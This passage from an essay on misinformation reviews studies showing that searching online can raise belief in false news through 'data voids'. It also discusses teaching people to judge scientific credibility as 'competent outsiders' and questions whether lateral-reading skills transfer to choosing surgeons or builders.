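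| Experiment | Rise in belief in true articles | Rise in belief in false articles | Change in the gap between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: separate groups | 7.2 points | 5.7 points | +1.5 points |
| 2: same people, before and after searching | 2.1 | 7.1 | −5.0 |
| 3: as in 2, but months after publication | 4.7 | 6.6 | −1.9 |
| 4: as in 2, with articles about Covid | 3.0 | 6.7 | −3.7 |
| 5: separate groups, with searches recorded | 15.0 | 10.7 | +4.3 |

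The last column is a simple subtraction, and some of these differences may be due to chance. But belief in false articles rose in all five experiments, while the gap in belief between true and false articles grew in two and shrank in three. Searching seems to have made people more trusting without reliably helping them tell true articles from false ones.

Aslett and colleagues attribute the effect to "data voids", topics or phrases for which a search engine finds little except unreliable pages. Unreliable websites often copy each other's stories and use phrases that careful newspapers would not. One false article warned of an "engineered famine". None of the participants' searches that included "famine" but not "engineered" returned an unreliable site, compared with 63% of searches that included both words. The reader then takes the same claim on several sites as independent confirmation,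 although the sites may all have copied one source, like the followers of Goldman's guru.

People who pasted in a false article's headline or web address got at least one unreliable site 77% of the time, compared with 21% for those who used other words. But only about 9% of searches were of this kind. By my arithmetic, they account for about a quarter of the searches that returned an unreliable site, so avoiding them wouldn't solve the whole problem. Even people whose searches returned only highly rated news sites believed false articles about as often as people who hadn't searched.

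Elsweiler, Donabauer and colleagues (2025), in *Query Smarter, Trust Better?*, reanalysed the recorded searches. People who recognised a false article had searched slightly more often and borrowed fewer words from its headline. The researchers then showed 200 people either one of four search tips, such as using their own words, or no tip. None of the tips significantly improved the quality of the results people found. Of those told to read all the results before writing their next search, 78% recognised their article as false, compared with 60% of those who got no tip. But the groups given the other three tips did worse than the group given none, and with about 40 people in each group, the one good result may be due to chance.

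These findings don't directly test lateral reading. Aslett's participants had no training in it and were checking whether a story was true, whereas a lateral reader starts by asking who published it. The German experiment included training in both kinds of search, and there was no sign that either backfired. Searching can also help without training. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, 104 people rated misleading videos as less credible after looking for information online. Still, looking up the publisher isn't always safe, because it can lead into something like a data void, as it did for the historian who found only pages by the organisation she was investigating.

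### Training outsiders to judge science

Some science educators want schools to teach people how to judge scientists. *Science literacy in the twenty-first century* (2024) argues that school science can't make anyone intellectually independent, because everyone depends on other people's expertise. It concludes that schools should produce "competent outsiders", who can judge whether a source is credible even though they can't judge the science itself.

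Jonathan Osborne, a former science teacher, is one of the leading supporters of the idea that this skill can be taught. In *Science Education in an Age of Misinformation*, Osborne, Pimentel and colleagues ask what scientists and teachers can do to develop it. According to Stanford Graduate School of Education, their proposals include changing the curriculum and preparing teachers better.

A competent outsider would ask about three things:

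- **Conflict of interest.** Scientific American's *To Fight Misinformation, We Need to Teach That Science Is Dynamic* suggests checking, for instance, whether a scientist who endorses a product works for the company that makes it.
- **Expertise.** Science is so specialised that a physicist's doctorate is little reason to believe what he says about vaccines.
- **Consensus.** An article for science teachers from NSTA recommends asking whether a source has a record of reporting faithfully what the relevant experts agree on.

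The NSTA article recommends starting with the source because people who spread disinformation don't argue honestly, so weighing their evidence wastes students' time.

These questions overlap with Goldman's criteria, but pupils would practise them at school instead of working them out as adults. They also improve on lateral reading alone, which can show a reader who is behind a claim without helping her judge it. The doctor in the sample lesson passes a simple check of his medical training but fails a check of his interests.

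The proposal still rests mostly on argument. Trials of lateral reading support the part about finding out who is speaking and what they stand to gain, but they don't show that pupils can recognise a scientific consensus or tell which specialty a question belongs to. The test of consensus protects people from most cranks, but it can also lead them to dismiss someone who is right, as it would have with Benjamin Jesty, the farmer who protected his family from smallpox.

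### From websites to surgeons

Psychologists distinguish near transfer, which is using what one has learned on a similar task, from far transfer, which is using it on a very different one. For people who have practised checking a website about wages, checking one about climate is near transfer, while choosing a doctor, a builder or an economist in person would be far transfer.

The trials found modest near transfer, meaning that people could apply the skill to tasks similar to those they had practised. Far transfer, to very different tasks, seems to be untested. Fendt and colleagues define the skill as judging the credibility of a text, so even their large collection of studies can't show whether training helps people choose better surgeons.

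There are reasons to doubt that skill at checking websites would carry over to judging a surgeon or a builder. In a test, students are told to evaluate a website, but nobody will remind Joan to check up on a surgeon while he is explaining her scan. Far less is written about a local builder than about a national lobby group, and a search for his name may bring up only his own advertisements. Lateral reading is also better for finding out who pays someone than for measuring skill. Joan can already see that the surgeon has a financial interest, and she needs to know how good his judgement is.

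The basic habit could still carry over. As in lateral reading, Joan could look beyond the builder's brochure to other sources. She could talk to customers he didn't choose for her, or pay an engineer who won't get the repair work. But the historians' difficulties suggest that people don't easily recognise when a method they know applies in a new setting, so a teacher might have to practise it with them on builders as well as websites.

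To test whether the skill carries over to new subjects, researchers could randomly assign people to a course on judging websites or to no course. Some months later, without mentioning the course, they would ask everyone to choose between pairs of surgeons and pairs of builders whose results the researchers knew. This would be much easier than measuring each person's ability, because the researchers would only need to compare the groups' averages. Suppose the course raised correct choices from 60% to 65%, and people's true accuracy had a standard deviation of 5 points. If each person made 20 choices, a study with about 90 people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

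### Borrowed judgement

Lateral readers judge an unknown website by trusting what other sources say about it. Fendt and colleagues say the method relies mainly on third parties' verdicts, and Wineburg and McGrew say the fact-checkers knew a great deal about which sources were reliable and which way those sources leaned. If people mostly extend trust they already have, as Levy argues, someone who already trusts unreliable newspapers will use lateral reading to confirm her mistakes.

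A reader might do worse by being thorough. Suppose she checks each website against three sources and accepts the majority's verdict, and the sources make their mistakes independently. If each source is right 70% of the time, the majority will be right 78% of the time, but if each is right only 40% of the time, the majority will be right just 35% of the time.

The worksheet for the sample lesson rightly has students explain how they know that the sources they used for checking are trustworthy. But they can't keep answering this by consulting more sources. At some point they have to rely on something they already trust or can see for themselves.

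The objection is weaker when a reader is looking for facts instead of verdicts. One fact-checker learned about the American College of Pediatricians from Wikipedia, which linked to critical reports by civil rights groups. One of the successful historians learned about it from a headline on Breitbart, a right-wing news site, about the College's dismay at a ruling on same-sex marriage. Both discovered, from very different sources, that the College campaigns on social questions. People who trust opposite newspapers can often establish who pays for an organisation, how many members it has and what it campaigns for, even if they disagree about whether those facts count against it.

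Trained students may do well on new subjects partly because they have learned to trust a few newspapers and encyclopedias that cover all of them. Researchers could rule this out by testing students on an invented country with its own newspapers, institutes and scandals. Students would have to work out from past reports which newspapers to believe before using them to check other sources. If the trained students still did better than untrained students, they would have learned how to judge sources as well as which ones to trust.
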